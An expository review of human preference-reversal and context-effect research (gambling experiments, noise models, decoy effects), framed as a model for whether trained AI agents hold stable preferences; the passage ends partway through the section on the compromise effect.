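# Constructed preferences and preference reversals in humans as a model for trained AI agents

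## What it means to construct a preference

A constructed preference is one that a person works out when asked, using whatever the question makes salient, rather than recalling it from a ranking already in memory. Psychologists developed the idea over the 1970s and 1980s, after experiments in which people gave contradictory answers to questions that should have been equivalent. AI models may also construct preferences, because they learn from text that people wrote and judgments that people made. Whether they do, and whether more capable systems would still do so, bears on a long-running argument about how such systems will behave.

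Suppose a woman can have either of two gambles, each worth $8 on average. One, which researchers call the P-bet (P for probability), gives an 80% chance of $10 and otherwise nothing. The other, the $-bet, gives a 20% chance of $40 and otherwise nothing. She picks the P-bet. Later, someone asks for the lowest price at which she would sell each, and she answers $7 for the P-bet and $11 for the $-bet. This conflict between her choice and her prices is a preference reversal.

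### What a stored ranking would require

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as an agent preferring X to Y. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Such a function can exist only if the agent's preferences are complete (for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). When options are risky, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

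The woman's choice fits this theory easily. If u is her utility of money, with u(0) = 0, the P-bet has expected utility 0.8 × u(10) and the $-bet has 0.2 × u(40), so she should pick the P-bet whenever u(40) is less than four times u(10). Many cautious people would make the same choice. For example, if her utility were the square root of the amount, the P-bet would be worth as much to her as a certain $6.40, and the $-bet as much as a certain $1.60.

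The lowest price she should accept for a gamble is the sum of money whose utility equals the gamble's expected utility. So if more money is always better for her, she should ask more for the gamble with the higher expected utility. Choosing the P-bet but asking more for the $-bet is inconsistent with every utility function that meets this condition.

The contradiction also appears without any function. If she priced the bets honestly, she is indifferent between $7 and the P-bet. She prefers the P-bet to the $-bet, and she is indifferent between the $-bet and $11. Together, these imply that she prefers $7 to $11. Since she surely doesn't, either her preferences are circular, or choosing and pricing reveal different preferences, or both.

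Most options differ in several attributes, and a tradeoff weight is how much one attribute or objective counts against another in a decision. The two bets differ in the chance of winning and the size of the prize. Someone who gives more weight to the chance when choosing and more weight to the prize when pricing will show the reversal described above.

A person who read answers off a stored ranking would give the same ranking however the question was asked. Theorists split this requirement into several invariances. One of these, procedure invariance, requires that choosing, pricing and rating all produce the same order. The woman with the two bets violates it, unless her preferences really are circular.

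The wording of the options should not affect preferences either. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment on lung cancer treatments in which some respondents read how many patients out of 100 survive surgery or radiation, and others read the same outcomes as numbers of deaths. The share of respondents who chose radiation was 18% when the outcomes were given as survival and 44% when they were given as deaths. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible to this effect than patients.

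*Context-Dependent Preferences* (Tversky and Simonson, 1993) reviews findings that the appeal of one option relative to another often depends on whether a third is present. An option's market share can even grow when the seller adds a competing option. If people had a stored value for each option, such as the P-bet, the other options available should not matter.

The idea that people have stored utility functions also assumes a precision that people rarely notice. Weber and Johnson point out in *Constructing Preferences from Memory* that the smooth curves in textbooks are infinitely precise, so any amount of one attribute has an exact compensating amount of another. Anyone who has tried to name the pay cut that would just offset a shorter commute may doubt that they had such a number in mind before they tried.

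### Noise, distortion, or no preference yet

Inconsistent answers do not by themselves prove that preferences are constructed. A perfectly stable preference could sit behind them, measured with noise. People get distracted, misread a figure, or press the wrong key. In machine learning the usual model of this is Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, write as

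P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

The probability of choosing c rises exponentially with its expected utility. The parameter β sets how reliable the chooser is. When β is zero the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the probability of choosing the best option approaches one.

If contradictions between choices and prices come from independent mistakes that are equally common in both tasks, they should run equally in both directions. Suppose the woman truly prefers the P-bet and makes a mistake one time in five in each task. She will choose the P-bet but price the $-bet higher 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2), and she will do the opposite 16% of the time as well. The contradictions lean one way only if mistakes are more common in one task. With errors in 10% of choices and 30% of prices, the split becomes 27% to 7%. The same error rates would tilt the split the other way among people who truly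 prefer the $-bet. A lopsided pattern therefore counts against the simplest noise model, but not against every noise model.

Some findings are harder to explain as noise. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) sets out a series of consistency principles. The first, perfect consistency, requires the same preference on every occasion, so any noise violates it. A weaker principle, regularity, requires only that adding an option never raises the chance that someone picks an option already there. Boltzmann choosers obey regularity however noisy their choices are, but the growing market share that Tversky and Simonson discuss violates it.

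Another possibility is that people have a stable preference, but the method of asking distorts their reports of it in a consistent direction. A person who prices the $-bet might start from the $40 prize and adjust downward for the poor odds, but not far enough. Her price would then be higher than the bet is worth to her. If this explanation is right, a better method would reveal which bet she prefers.

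According to the construction explanation, there was no preference to recover. The best-known statement of this view is *The construction of preference* by the psychologist Paul Slovic (1995), which opens with a joke about three baseball umpires that he takes from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. One umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, one calls them as they are, and one insists that "they ain't nothing till I call them." The last umpire's view implies that values come into being when people are asked about them. The umpires don't quite match the explanations here, since the one who calls pitches as he sees them could be suffering from noise or from distortion. Slovic concludes from the evidence that people build an answer on the spot rather than consult a "master list" of preferences. They may start from a number and adjust it, rely on the most prominent attribute, ignore differences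 that seem minor, or add considerations that make one option look plainly better.

Slovic limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as gambles, jobs, homes and surgical treatments, so it doesn't cover a lifelong tea drinker asked about tea. The claim is still strong, and much of the evidence for it would also fit the view that people have preferences but report them with distortion. Starting from $40 and adjusting too little could be a faulty way of reporting an existing preference or the process that produces one. Slovic notes that calling the $-bet "overpriced" does not imply that the choice shows the true preference and the price does not.

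Convergence across methods would distinguish a distorted preference from a constructed one. If careful methods, plain wording and time to think all led a person to the same ranking, distortion would be the natural reading, although a sceptic could reply that the careful methods had built the ranking. If each method kept producing its own stable ranking, there would be little for "the true preference" to refer to. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list similar signs of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, survives equivalent rewording, predicts what the person does, and fits with related attitudes. They also distinguish a constructed preference from a non-attitude, which is an answer someone gives only because they were asked. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference carries some information about the person's values, because it reflects considerations they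 care about, even though the weight each one gets depends on the moment.

### Choosing how to choose

According to John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, people construct preferences using several decision strategies and switch among them. Under weighted adding, a person scores each option by multiplying the value of each attribute by its importance and summing the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. Under the lexicographic rule, the person chooses the option that is best on the most important attribute and ignores the other attributes. Under elimination by aspects, the person sets a cutoff on the most important attribute, drops every option below it, and moves to the next attribute until one option remains.

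For the two gambles, multiplying each prize by its probability gives a tie at $8. Under the lexicographic rule, someone who looks first at the chance of winning chooses the P-bet, while someone who looks first at the prize chooses the $-bet. A question that draws attention to one attribute can therefore determine the answer even when the bets stay the same.

Such shortcuts can be fairly accurate with much less effort. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, simulated ten strategies on thousands of random problems. They measured effort by counting elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two, and accuracy by how much of the gap between a random pick and the weighted-adding pick a strategy closed. Where the attributes differed greatly in importance, the lexicographic rule achieved about 90% of the possible accuracy for about 40%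 of the effort. No shortcut did well on every kind of problem. Under a severe limit on the number of steps, weighted adding fell from a perfect score to about 0.2 in one type of problem, while elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. In two experiments that tracked which information people looked at, their behavior changed with time pressure and the kind of problem, largely in line with the simulation results.

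The simulation shows that contradictory answers can come from a sensible way to save mental effort. It does not show that people lack stable tradeoff weights, because each problem came with the importance of every attribute already fixed, and the strategies differed only in how much of that information they used. A person with a complete set of values but little time would also switch rules and sometimes contradict herself.

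In their later work, *Constructive processes in decision making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1993) describe people who notice things about a problem as they work on it and change their approach midway, rather than choosing the right strategy at the start. In *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) argue that people often lack well-defined preferences because they don't have the processing capacity to work them all out in advance.

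Weber and Johnson hold that people assemble their preferences from memory, and that what comes to mind depends on the moment. This is a middle position between the views that preferences are fixed and that people build them from nothing. In one experiment they describe, visitors to an online furniture shop first saw a page with either a background of blue sky and clouds or another background. Those who saw the clouds, which bring comfort to mind, were more likely to pick a comfortable, expensive couch over a cheaper, less comfortable one. The couches and prices were the same for both groups, and the background changed only how much weight visitors gave comfort relative to price.

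### From people to AI models

Developers make a language model in two broad steps. They first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into one that answers questions and carries out tasks. In one common method, human annotators compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their marks and gives each answer a single score. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. Other kinds of post-training use judgments by AI models, or rewards for completing a task.

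Human patterns could enter at either step. The training text shows people choosing, haggling and justifying themselves, and it includes published accounts of the gambling experiments, so a model that predicts such text well might reproduce the reversal or the textbook correction of it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators comparing answers often construct their preferences on the spot when a question is ambiguous or involves values, and that reward models may learn the effects of framing along with the values. They accept that when one answer is clearly better, the judgments probably reflect stable preferences.

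Researchers disagree about whether any of this would last in a highly capable system. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it started with. If the woman with the two bets will buy as well as sell at her stated prices, a dealer can sell her the $-bet for $11, swap it for the P-bet, which she prefers, and buy that back for $7. She is $4 poorer and holds neither bet. According to the coherence argument, which generalizes from such cases, an agent that can't be represented as maximizing a single expected utility will lose things it values, so capable agents will come to be representable that way. An agent with several objectives would then trade them off at the same fixed weights in every situation. AI alignment researchers have traditionally assumed that sufficiently advanced systems will fit expected utility theory, according to Zhi-Xuan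 and colleagues, who reject the assumption. If the coherence argument is right, shifting tradeoffs in present models are a temporary defect, and the important question is which weights a system ends up with. If it is wrong, a very capable agent could go on weighing its objectives differently from one situation to the next, and tests in one setting would be a poor guide to its behavior in another.

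## Human choices compared with the prices people state

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic predicted preference reversals before they observed any. In an earlier experiment, they had found that the odds mattered most when people chose between gambles or rated them, while the sums of money mattered most when people priced them. So someone might choose a P-bet over a $-bet because the P-bet has good odds, and later put a higher price on the $-bet because it has a large prize. They tested this prediction in three experiments, reported in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971).

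### Three experiments and a casino

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates looked at 12 pairs of bets and chose between a P-bet and a $-bet with about the same average value in each. One P-bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The $-bet paired with it gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. After about an hour of other work, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. All the money was imaginary. In the six pairs analyzed in detail, 127 of the 173 students priced the $-bet higher every time they had chosen the P-bet. The opposite contradiction, choosing the $-bet and pricing the P-bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it.

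The students also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). When they chose the P-bet, the average rating was 3.10 if they later contradicted themselves and 3.06 if they didn't. So the reversals don't seem to come from students who had no real opinion when they chose.

The second experiment asked 66 students for the highest price they would pay to play each bet in 49 pairs. Reversals were less common than with selling prices. Selling prices for the $-bets had averaged $3.56 above the bets' expected value, while buying prices averaged a few cents below it. The difference in reversals is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory, which permits some reversals with buying prices, because the price comes out of the buyer's winnings and so changes the gamble, but none with selling prices, where they were more common.

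The 14 men in the third experiment had good reason to answer carefully. They played the bets on a roulette wheel for real payments of 80 cents to $8. They made each choice and named each price three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. According to notes that Lichtenstein and Slovic kept with a transcript of his interview, one participant chose the same P-bet over the $-bet all three times. He asked 400 points for the P-bet each time, but 500, 650 and 550 points for the $-bet.

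To get sellers to state their true prices, the researchers used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. The seller names a price for a bet, and then an offer is drawn at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells at the offer; otherwise she plays the bet. If the bet is worth $8 to her, her best policy is to name $8. If she asks for $11 and the offer is $9, she keeps a bet she would rather have sold. If she asks for $6 and the offer is $7, she sells for less than the bet is worth to her.

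Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, then repeated the experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. A professional dealer ran the game with a computer screen and a roulette wheel. The 44 volunteers who completed all 53 games included seven dealers. They played with their own money, and the largest loss was $82.75. In favorable pairs, players priced the $-bet higher 81% of the time after choosing the P-bet, and priced the P-bet higher 10% of the time after choosing the $-bet.

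| Experiment | Chose P-bet, priced $-bet higher | Chose $-bet, priced P-bet higher | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, imaginary money, selling prices | 42.5% | 3.1% | 54.4% |
| 1971, imaginary money, buying prices | 27.1% | 12.7% | 60.2% |
| 1971, real money, selling prices | 32.1% | 4.8% | 63.1% |
| Las Vegas, favorable bets, selling prices | 38.2% | 5.2% | 56.6% |

The casino players also faced unfavorable bets, which were mirror images of the favorable ones, and could pay the dealer to get out of them. Lichtenstein and Slovic expected the pattern to flip, because people would focus on the $-bet's large possible loss and offer too much to avoid it. As predicted, players who chose the $-bet from an unfavorable pair gave the P-bet the better price 76% of the time, while the opposite contradiction occurred 20% of the time. This result rules out two mundane explanations of the original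 effect, that people pad their prices or that they enjoy playing and so ask too much to sell. Either tendency would have produced the reverse result. The figures exclude 182 of the 530 unfavorable pairs, mostly because the player asked to be paid for one bet and offered to pay to escape the other.

### Economists try to remove the effect

Economists had reasons to doubt these results, because the first two experiments used imaginary money and participants in the third didn't learn until the end how points converted into dollars. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments they described as "designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics." Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, reviews these experiments and the studies that followed.

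Grether and Plott used the 1971 bets and split their participants into two groups. One group was paid a flat $7. The other played for real money, but only one randomly selected answer counted, so that winnings during the session couldn't make anyone bolder. Among choices of the P-bet, 56% conflicted with the participants' own prices in the flat-fee group and 70% in the group with real incentives. A second experiment tested whether the word "sell" had made people instinctively haggle. The researchers asked for the exact sum that would leave people indifferent between the money and the bet, without mentioning selling, and reversals were about as frequent. Grether and Plott concluded that the effect was real and inconsistent with standard preference theory.

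The rate that rose from 56% to 70% counts only people who chose the P-bet, so it depends on how many people did. The rise therefore may not mean that money made people less consistent. Suppose 50% of one group choose the P-bet and 20% price it higher than the other bet, while in a second group 70% choose it and 40% price it higher. The gap between choices and prices is 30 points in both groups, but the rate could be 70% in the first and 57% in the second.

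Other economists made stronger attempts to eliminate preference reversals. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel multiplied the stakes by 100 in play money and had 84 participants compete for shares of 2,000 Swiss francs. The reversal rate was 45%, compared with 67% for the same four pairs in Grether and Plott's experiment. Repeating the whole procedure reduced the rate a little more, but not by a statistically significant amount. Robert Reilly put $4 in cash on each participant's desk at the start, so that gains and losses would feel real, and told some participants the expected value of every bet. That information reduced reversals significantly, but they remained common.

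### Why the direction matters

In the 1971 experiment with real money, 37% of the answers were contradictory. That total alone is weak evidence against the theory of rational choice, because people with a fixed ranking who sometimes make mistakes could produce any total up to 50%. Braga therefore argues that the challenge to the theory is that one kind of reversal is more common than the other. Some economists disagree, and some studies report only the total.

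The excess of predicted reversals over opposite ones equals the share of people who choose the P-bet minus the share who price it higher. In the first 1971 experiment, the excess was 39.4 points (42.5 − 3.1). Students chose the P-bet 51.0% of the time and priced it higher 11.6% of the time, a difference of 39.4 points.

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless answers could produce such a gap. Their model gives each person a probability p of truly preferring the P-bet, the same for choosing and pricing. People then report the wrong bet with probability r when choosing and s when pricing. The two kinds of reversal should occur with these probabilities:

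Predicted: p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

Opposite: pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s

Solving for p from the observed answers gave values of p(1 − p) between 0.27 and 0.32 in the three experiments. No probability can satisfy this, because p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is one half. If p were one half, the two formulas would give the same number for any r and s, and the two kinds of reversal would be equally common, but they were far from equal in all three experiments.

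This model allows errors to be more common in pricing than in choosing, but it assumes that everyone has the same two error rates and that a person who barely prefers the P-bet is no more likely to make an error than one who strongly prefers it. The 2026 challenge to this literature starts from that weakness.

### Weights that change with the task

In 1988 Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic proposed a general model of such gaps, which they called contingent weighting. In this model the tradeoff weights depend on the task. For gambles with two attributes, a simple version is

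score = w × (score on probability) + (1 − w) × (score on payoff)

where w is the weight on probability. Take the woman who chose between an 80% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $40. On probability, the P-bet scores 0.8 and the $-bet 0.2. On payoff, counting $40 as 1, the P-bet scores 0.25 and the $-bet 1.

If a person gives probability a weight of 0.65 when she chooses, the P-bet scores 0.61 and the $-bet 0.48, so she takes the P-bet. If the weight drops to 0.4 when she sets prices, the P-bet scores 0.47 and the $-bet 0.68, so she asks more for the $-bet. The ranking reverses when the weight falls below about 0.56, even though her view of each attribute is the same in both tasks.

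A model in which the weights can change freely could fit almost any reversal, so it has to include an explanation of why they change in a particular direction. One possible explanation is scale compatibility, the idea that an attribute gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. A price is a sum of money, so payoffs count for more in pricing than in choosing. Lichtenstein and Slovic had proposed that people pricing a bet start from the prize and adjust too little for the odds. Scale compatibility would explain the small adjustment, because the prize is already in dollars and the odds have to be converted. The P-bet is worth only slightly less than its prize, so the error is mostly in the price of the $-bet.

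Their second experiment offers some direct evidence that choices and prices don't come from a single ranking. Across its 49 pairs, the ratio between the two prizes correlated 0.55 with how many people priced the $-bet higher, but barely correlated with how many chose the P-bet (−0.03). The possible losses affected choices but hardly affected prices. People chose the P-bet 73% of the time when the $-bet carried the larger possible loss, and 34% of the time when the P-bet did. If a single ranking produced both, anything that affected the prices should have affected the choices as well.

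The participants' own explanations also fit this. After the third experiment, the researchers interviewed 11 of the 14 men and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after the experimenter walked them through a money pump, and two refused to change anything. One man said he had looked at the odds when choosing and at the points when bidding. Another said his view of the $-bet changed "because it wasn't being compared with something."

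### Circular preferences or wrong prices

A defender of stable preferences could still explain reversals in two ways. One was to accept that preferences can be circular. Under regret theory, for instance, people anticipate how they would feel about the option they turned down, so they can prefer the P-bet to the $-bet, the $-bet to $9, and $9 to the P-bet. People with such preferences would report them accurately in both the choice and pricing tasks and still show a reversal.

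The other explanation was that the pricing procedure caused the reversals. The argument that people do best by stating their true value under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure relies on the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that a preference between two lotteries not depend on any part they have in common. Someone who violates this axiom might have stable preferences and still state a price that differs from what the bet is worth to her.

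In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested whether the experimental procedure or circular preferences explained the reversals, in *The causes of preference reversal*. To avoid the problem with the procedure, they made only the order of the two prices matter. They picked a pair of bets at random and gave the participant an even chance of playing the bet he had chosen or the bet he had priced higher. To detect circular preferences, they asked people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. The useful cases were those in which this sum fell between the two stated prices.

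The woman above priced the P-bet at $7 and the $-bet at $11, so a fixed sum of $9 would do. If her prices are right, she should take the $-bet over $9 and take $9 over the P-bet. Her further choices reveal where the contradiction comes from:

| Her choices against $9 | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Takes the $-bet over $9, and $9 over the P-bet | Prices fit her choices, preferences are circular |
| Takes $9 over both bets | She overpriced the $-bet |
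| Takes both bets over $9 | She underpriced the P-bet |
| Takes the P-bet over $9, and $9 over the $-bet | She mispriced both |

Only about 10% of the reversals were circular. Overpricing of the $-bet alone accounted for nearly two thirds, and the rest involved underpricing of the P-bet, alone or together with overpricing of the $-bet. Tversky and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a failure of procedure invariance, which they attributed to scale compatibility. They found a similar reversal with delayed payments, where people chose one future payment over another but set a higher immediate cash value on the one they had turned down.

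Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, give two reasons for caution about this diagnosis. First, only the order of the prices affected what people received, so nobody had a reason to get the amounts right, and a finding of overpricing depends on the amounts. Second, a person's preferences might be circular only for some sums of money, and a test with one preset sum could easily miss them. For delayed payments, Li and Loomes (2022), in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, found reversals at similar levels even after allowing for considerable variability in people's answers, but they disagree with the 1990 paper about what causes most of them.

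### Preferences that vary from moment to moment

Loomes and Pogrebna based their experiments on the observation that people often answer the same question differently on different occasions. In a 1951 study by Mosteller and Nogee, one man never accepted a particular gamble when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted it at 16 cents. For prizes in between, he accepted from 7% to 93% of the time, more often as the prize grew. On this view, a person has a range of values for a bet, and each answer is drawn from that range.

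Some theorists think this imprecision could create the lopsided pattern. MacCrimmon and Smith pointed out that the $-bet leaves more room for a high price. Asking $15 for an 80% chance of $10 is clearly a mistake, since the bet pays at most $10, but asking $15 for a 20% chance of $40 is only optimistic. People who aren't sure of their values could therefore overprice the $-bet without making an obvious mistake. If they had to answer with a probability instead of a price, the opposite pattern should appear. Scale compatibility predicts the same thing, so the two ideas are hard to tell apart. Collins and James (2015) combine elements of both, attributing the reversals to randomness in choice and to whether people answer in money or in probabilities.

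Loomes and Pogrebna inferred people's values by having them choose repeatedly between a bet and various sums of money. With these inferred values, the classic reversal largely disappeared, and the few reversals that remained were small. When they then asked the same people to state their values directly, with incentives for accuracy, the reversal came back strongly. So the choices were noisy but mostly free of cycles, which supports the 1990 conclusion about circular preferences. However, participants overvalued both the P-bets and the $-bets, whereas the 1990 paper had reported some underpricing of P-bets.

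Random error alone does not easily explain this. The same people gave fairly consistent answers within each task, but their answers conflicted between the two tasks. They seem to have had a different stable ranking for each method.

### How large a gap stable preferences allow

The strongest challenge to this literature is *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026). It shows that a population whose preferences never change can produce the classic gap between choices and stated prices, as long as people differ from one another and the noise in choosing differs from the noise in pricing.

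Suppose a lottery is always worth $12 to a man, but he judges that value with a normally distributed error, whose standard deviation is $4 when he chooses and $2 when he states a price. If he is offered either the lottery or $10, he should take the lottery, but he will take the $10 about 31% of the time. He will state a value below $10 only about 16% of the time. He looks more cautious when he chooses, although his underlying value is the same, because larger errors bring his answers closer to an even split. If the lottery were worth $8 to him, the gap would reverse, and he would take the cash about 69% of the time but state a value below $10 about 84% of the time.

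In O'Donoghue and colleagues' model, a person chooses a sure sum y over a lottery when y is at least y* + e, where y* is what the lottery is worth to that person and e is random error. The value the person states for the lottery is also y* plus an error, which may have a different spread. Preferences are stable if y* is the same in both tasks. The traditional test of stability is whether the share of people who choose the sure sum equals the share whose stated values favor it. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that these shares can differ even when preferences are stable. If one task is noisier than the other, then under common assumptions about the shape of preferences and errors, the shares match only if the sure sum equals the population's average value for the lottery.

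The implications of stable preferences depend on what else one assumes. If each person's errors are symmetric, so that overshooting is as likely as undershooting, the two shares can't differ by more than 50 percentage points. If preferences are also symmetric around the average and unrelated to the errors, both shares must lie on the same side of 50%. These are the strictest assumptions they use in this kind of test, and they still allow half of all possible results.

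They applied these tests to two sets of experiments. The first has 323 earlier experiments, mostly on preference reversals. The second has 424 from two recent studies by McGranaghan and colleagues, in which the same people both made choices and gave valuations.

| | 323 earlier experiments | 424 within-subject experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Choices look more cautious than valuations | 72% | 80% |
| Reject equal shares (traditional two-sided test) | 67% | 55% |
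| Reject stable preferences, strictest assumptions | 20% | 12% |
| Reject stable preferences, symmetric errors only | 3% | 0% |

Even under the strictest assumptions, 80% of the earlier experiments and 88% of the newer ones are compatible with stable preferences. In the newer data, people's choices were about twice as variable as their valuations. In roughly 70% of the observations, the safe option's terms were also worse than the average valuation required. Noisy choices produce the classic gap between choices and valuations under these conditions.

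The early results mostly pass the test too. In Las Vegas, players chose the P-bet from favorable pairs 47% of the time and priced it higher 14% of the time. Both figures are below half, so the test can't reject stable preferences. The figures from the first 1971 experiment, 51% and 12%, are outside the permitted region by one percentage point.

But this test is very lenient because it doesn't limit how much noisier choices can be than prices. Many experiments pass only because it allows extreme differences in noise. If errors and preferences are bell-shaped, a rough calculation from the pooled Las Vegas figures implies that choices would have to be about 16 times as variable as prices, which would make the choices little better than coin flips. That is hard to believe when newer data suggest a factor of two and most of the students in the first 1971 experiment never described a preference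 as slight. O'Donoghue and colleagues themselves say that tests of this kind have little power to detect instability.

The within-subject data support a sharper test because they link each person's choices to that person's stated value. They also contain 84 groupings in which everyone valued the same comparison and made a choice about it, but the sum of money in the choice varied from person to person. If preferences and errors follow bell-shaped distributions, a grouping's choices give one estimate of the average value and its valuations give another. Greater noise in one task flattens the pattern of answers but doesn't move its center, so the two estimates should agree if preferences are stable.

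O'Donoghue and colleagues reject equality of the two average shares in 77% of the groupings with one statistical method and 82% with another. The coarse test and the sharp one can give different results on the same data because the coarse test only checks whether each share is above or below 50%, and two quite different shares can fall on the same side.

The rejections went in both directions, although the literature would suggest only one. People were more cautious when choosing than when valuing in 54% of the groupings by one method and 48% by the other, which is about what chance would give. The direction depended on the type of problem. When people compared a sure sum with a two-outcome lottery, their choices tended to be more cautious than their valuations, as in the classic experiments. When the lottery had three outcomes, their valuations tended to be more cautious. Comparisons between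 two lotteries with two outcomes each showed no clear tendency.

Some of these rejections could reflect the models' assumptions rather than people's preferences. The bell-shaped model requires symmetry, and the stated valuations were visibly skewed. The newer studies also weren't designed to produce reversals. They collected valuations with price lists, in which people make a series of choices down a page instead of naming a price from scratch, so the valuation task was more like choosing. The lack of direction in these data therefore doesn't rule out real overpricing of $-bets, particularly since Loomes and Pogrebna found the classic pattern after allowing for noise in a different way.

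The 2026 results weaken the older view that any gap between people's choices and the prices they state proves they have no stable preferences. They also cast doubt on scale compatibility as a complete explanation, because it gives no obvious reason why a third outcome would reverse the direction of the gap. O'Donoghue and colleagues leave the cause of that pattern to be identified by experiments designed for the purpose, which would collect both choices and valuations from the same people.

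## Human choices when the options, the comparison or the starting point change

People's preferences can also shift when the question stays the same and only the other options change. Suppose a shop sells two beers. Beer A costs $1.80 for a six-pack and scored 50 out of 100 for quality in a blind taste test. Beer B costs $2.60 and scored 70. The choice depends on how much the extra quality is worth to the drinker. Someone with a stored tradeoff between price and quality would apply that tradeoff whatever other beers the shop sold.

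### The attraction effect

Now the shop adds a third beer:

| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A (target) | $1.80 | 50 |
| B (competitor) | $2.60 | 70 |
| C (decoy) | $1.80 | 40 |

Beer C is a decoy. It costs the same as A and tastes worse, so nobody who has noticed A should buy it. C is cheaper than B, so it isn't clearly worse than B. The attraction effect is a rise in A's share of sales when C becomes available.

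Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, used these beers, along with cars, restaurants, lotteries, television sets and film. They had 153 business students choose from sets in which the decoy was dominated by one option for some groups and by its rival for others. Hardly anyone picked the decoy, but adding it raised the target's share by about 9 percentage points on average, with increases in 18 of 24 cases.

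The decoy's effect depended on its position. A decoy like C, which matches the target on its strong attribute and is worse on its weak one, raised the target's share by 13 points. A decoy priced at $2.20 with a quality of 50, which is worse than A only on price, raised it by 4 points, which was not statistically significant. C may work by widening the range of quality on offer, which would make the 20-point quality gap between A and B look smaller. But lowering the decoy's quality from 40 to 30 widens the range further, and decoys of that kind worked no better.

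Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. They switched between target and competitor in 109 of 541 choices, 69 times from the target to the competitor and 40 times the other way. The target's share was only 3 points higher with the decoy, and much of the switching looks like ordinary inconsistency. Huber and colleagues suspected that some students repeated their earlier answers, which would hide part of the effect.

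### Why regularity matters

Recall that under regularity, a new option cannot raise the share of an existing one. In symbols, if every option in set S is also in the larger set T, then

Pr(x chosen from S) ≥ Pr(x chosen from T)

The attraction effect breaks this rule, so it conflicts with random utility models, which are much more general than a single fixed utility function. In these models, people can differ from one another and each person's utilities can vary from moment to moment. The only restriction is that the probabilities of the various utilities don't depend on which options are on offer. Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues point out in *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects* that all such models obey regularity.

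Each draw of utilities ranks the three beers. If A ranks above both B and C in a draw, it would also win a choice between just A and B. Adding C therefore can't increase A's share, so no fixed distribution of utilities can produce the attraction effect, however much people differ or their moods vary.

Most of the 1982 evidence compares groups of students, which isn't a serious weakness. If regularity holds for every person, it also holds for the group average, so a violation between well-matched groups means that some individuals violate it.

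Group data can also show a preference reversal that no individual makes. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives an example with two people. One picks x over y 20% of the time, and picks x 30% of the time once z is available. The other goes from 70% to 80%. On average x rises from 45% to 55%, so the overall favorite changes from y to x, but neither person's favorite changes. Both violate regularity, but each could have a fixed ranking and make errors that depend on which options are available. To rule that out, an experimenter has to show that the same person favors x next to one decoy and y next to another.

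Strong violations of random utility by individuals may be uncommon. Davis-Stober and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose from every possible subset of a group of options. Only four of the 141 participants gave strong evidence against random utility. Much of the evidence against random utility comes from studies of decoys.

### Similarity and compromise

The similarity effect, which Amos Tversky explained in *Elimination by Aspects* (1972), is the tendency of a new option to take most of its share from the option it resembles. Here the new beer, D, is nearly the same as B but slightly cheaper and slightly worse:

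| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1.80 | 50 |
| B | $2.60 | 70 |
| D | $2.50 | 68 |

Suppose half of all drinkers care mainly about price and half mainly about quality. Without D, A and B sell equally. When D is added, the drinkers who care about price still buy A, while those who care about quality see B and D as much the same and split evenly between them. A then has 50% of sales, and B and D have 25% each.

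This breaks the constant ratio rule, which is stricter than regularity and requires the ratio between two options' shares to stay the same when a third option is added. A and B started with equal shares, so under the rule their shares should stay equal. The Boltzmann model satisfies the rule, so it can't reproduce the similarity effect. A random utility model can, because in this example nobody's tastes changed and no beer's share rose. The similarity effect is therefore poor evidence that people construct their preferences.

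The compromise effect is harder to explain with stable tastes. It occurs when a new option makes an existing one the middle of the range:

| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1.80 | 50 |
| B | $2.60 | 70 |
| E | $3.40 | 90 |

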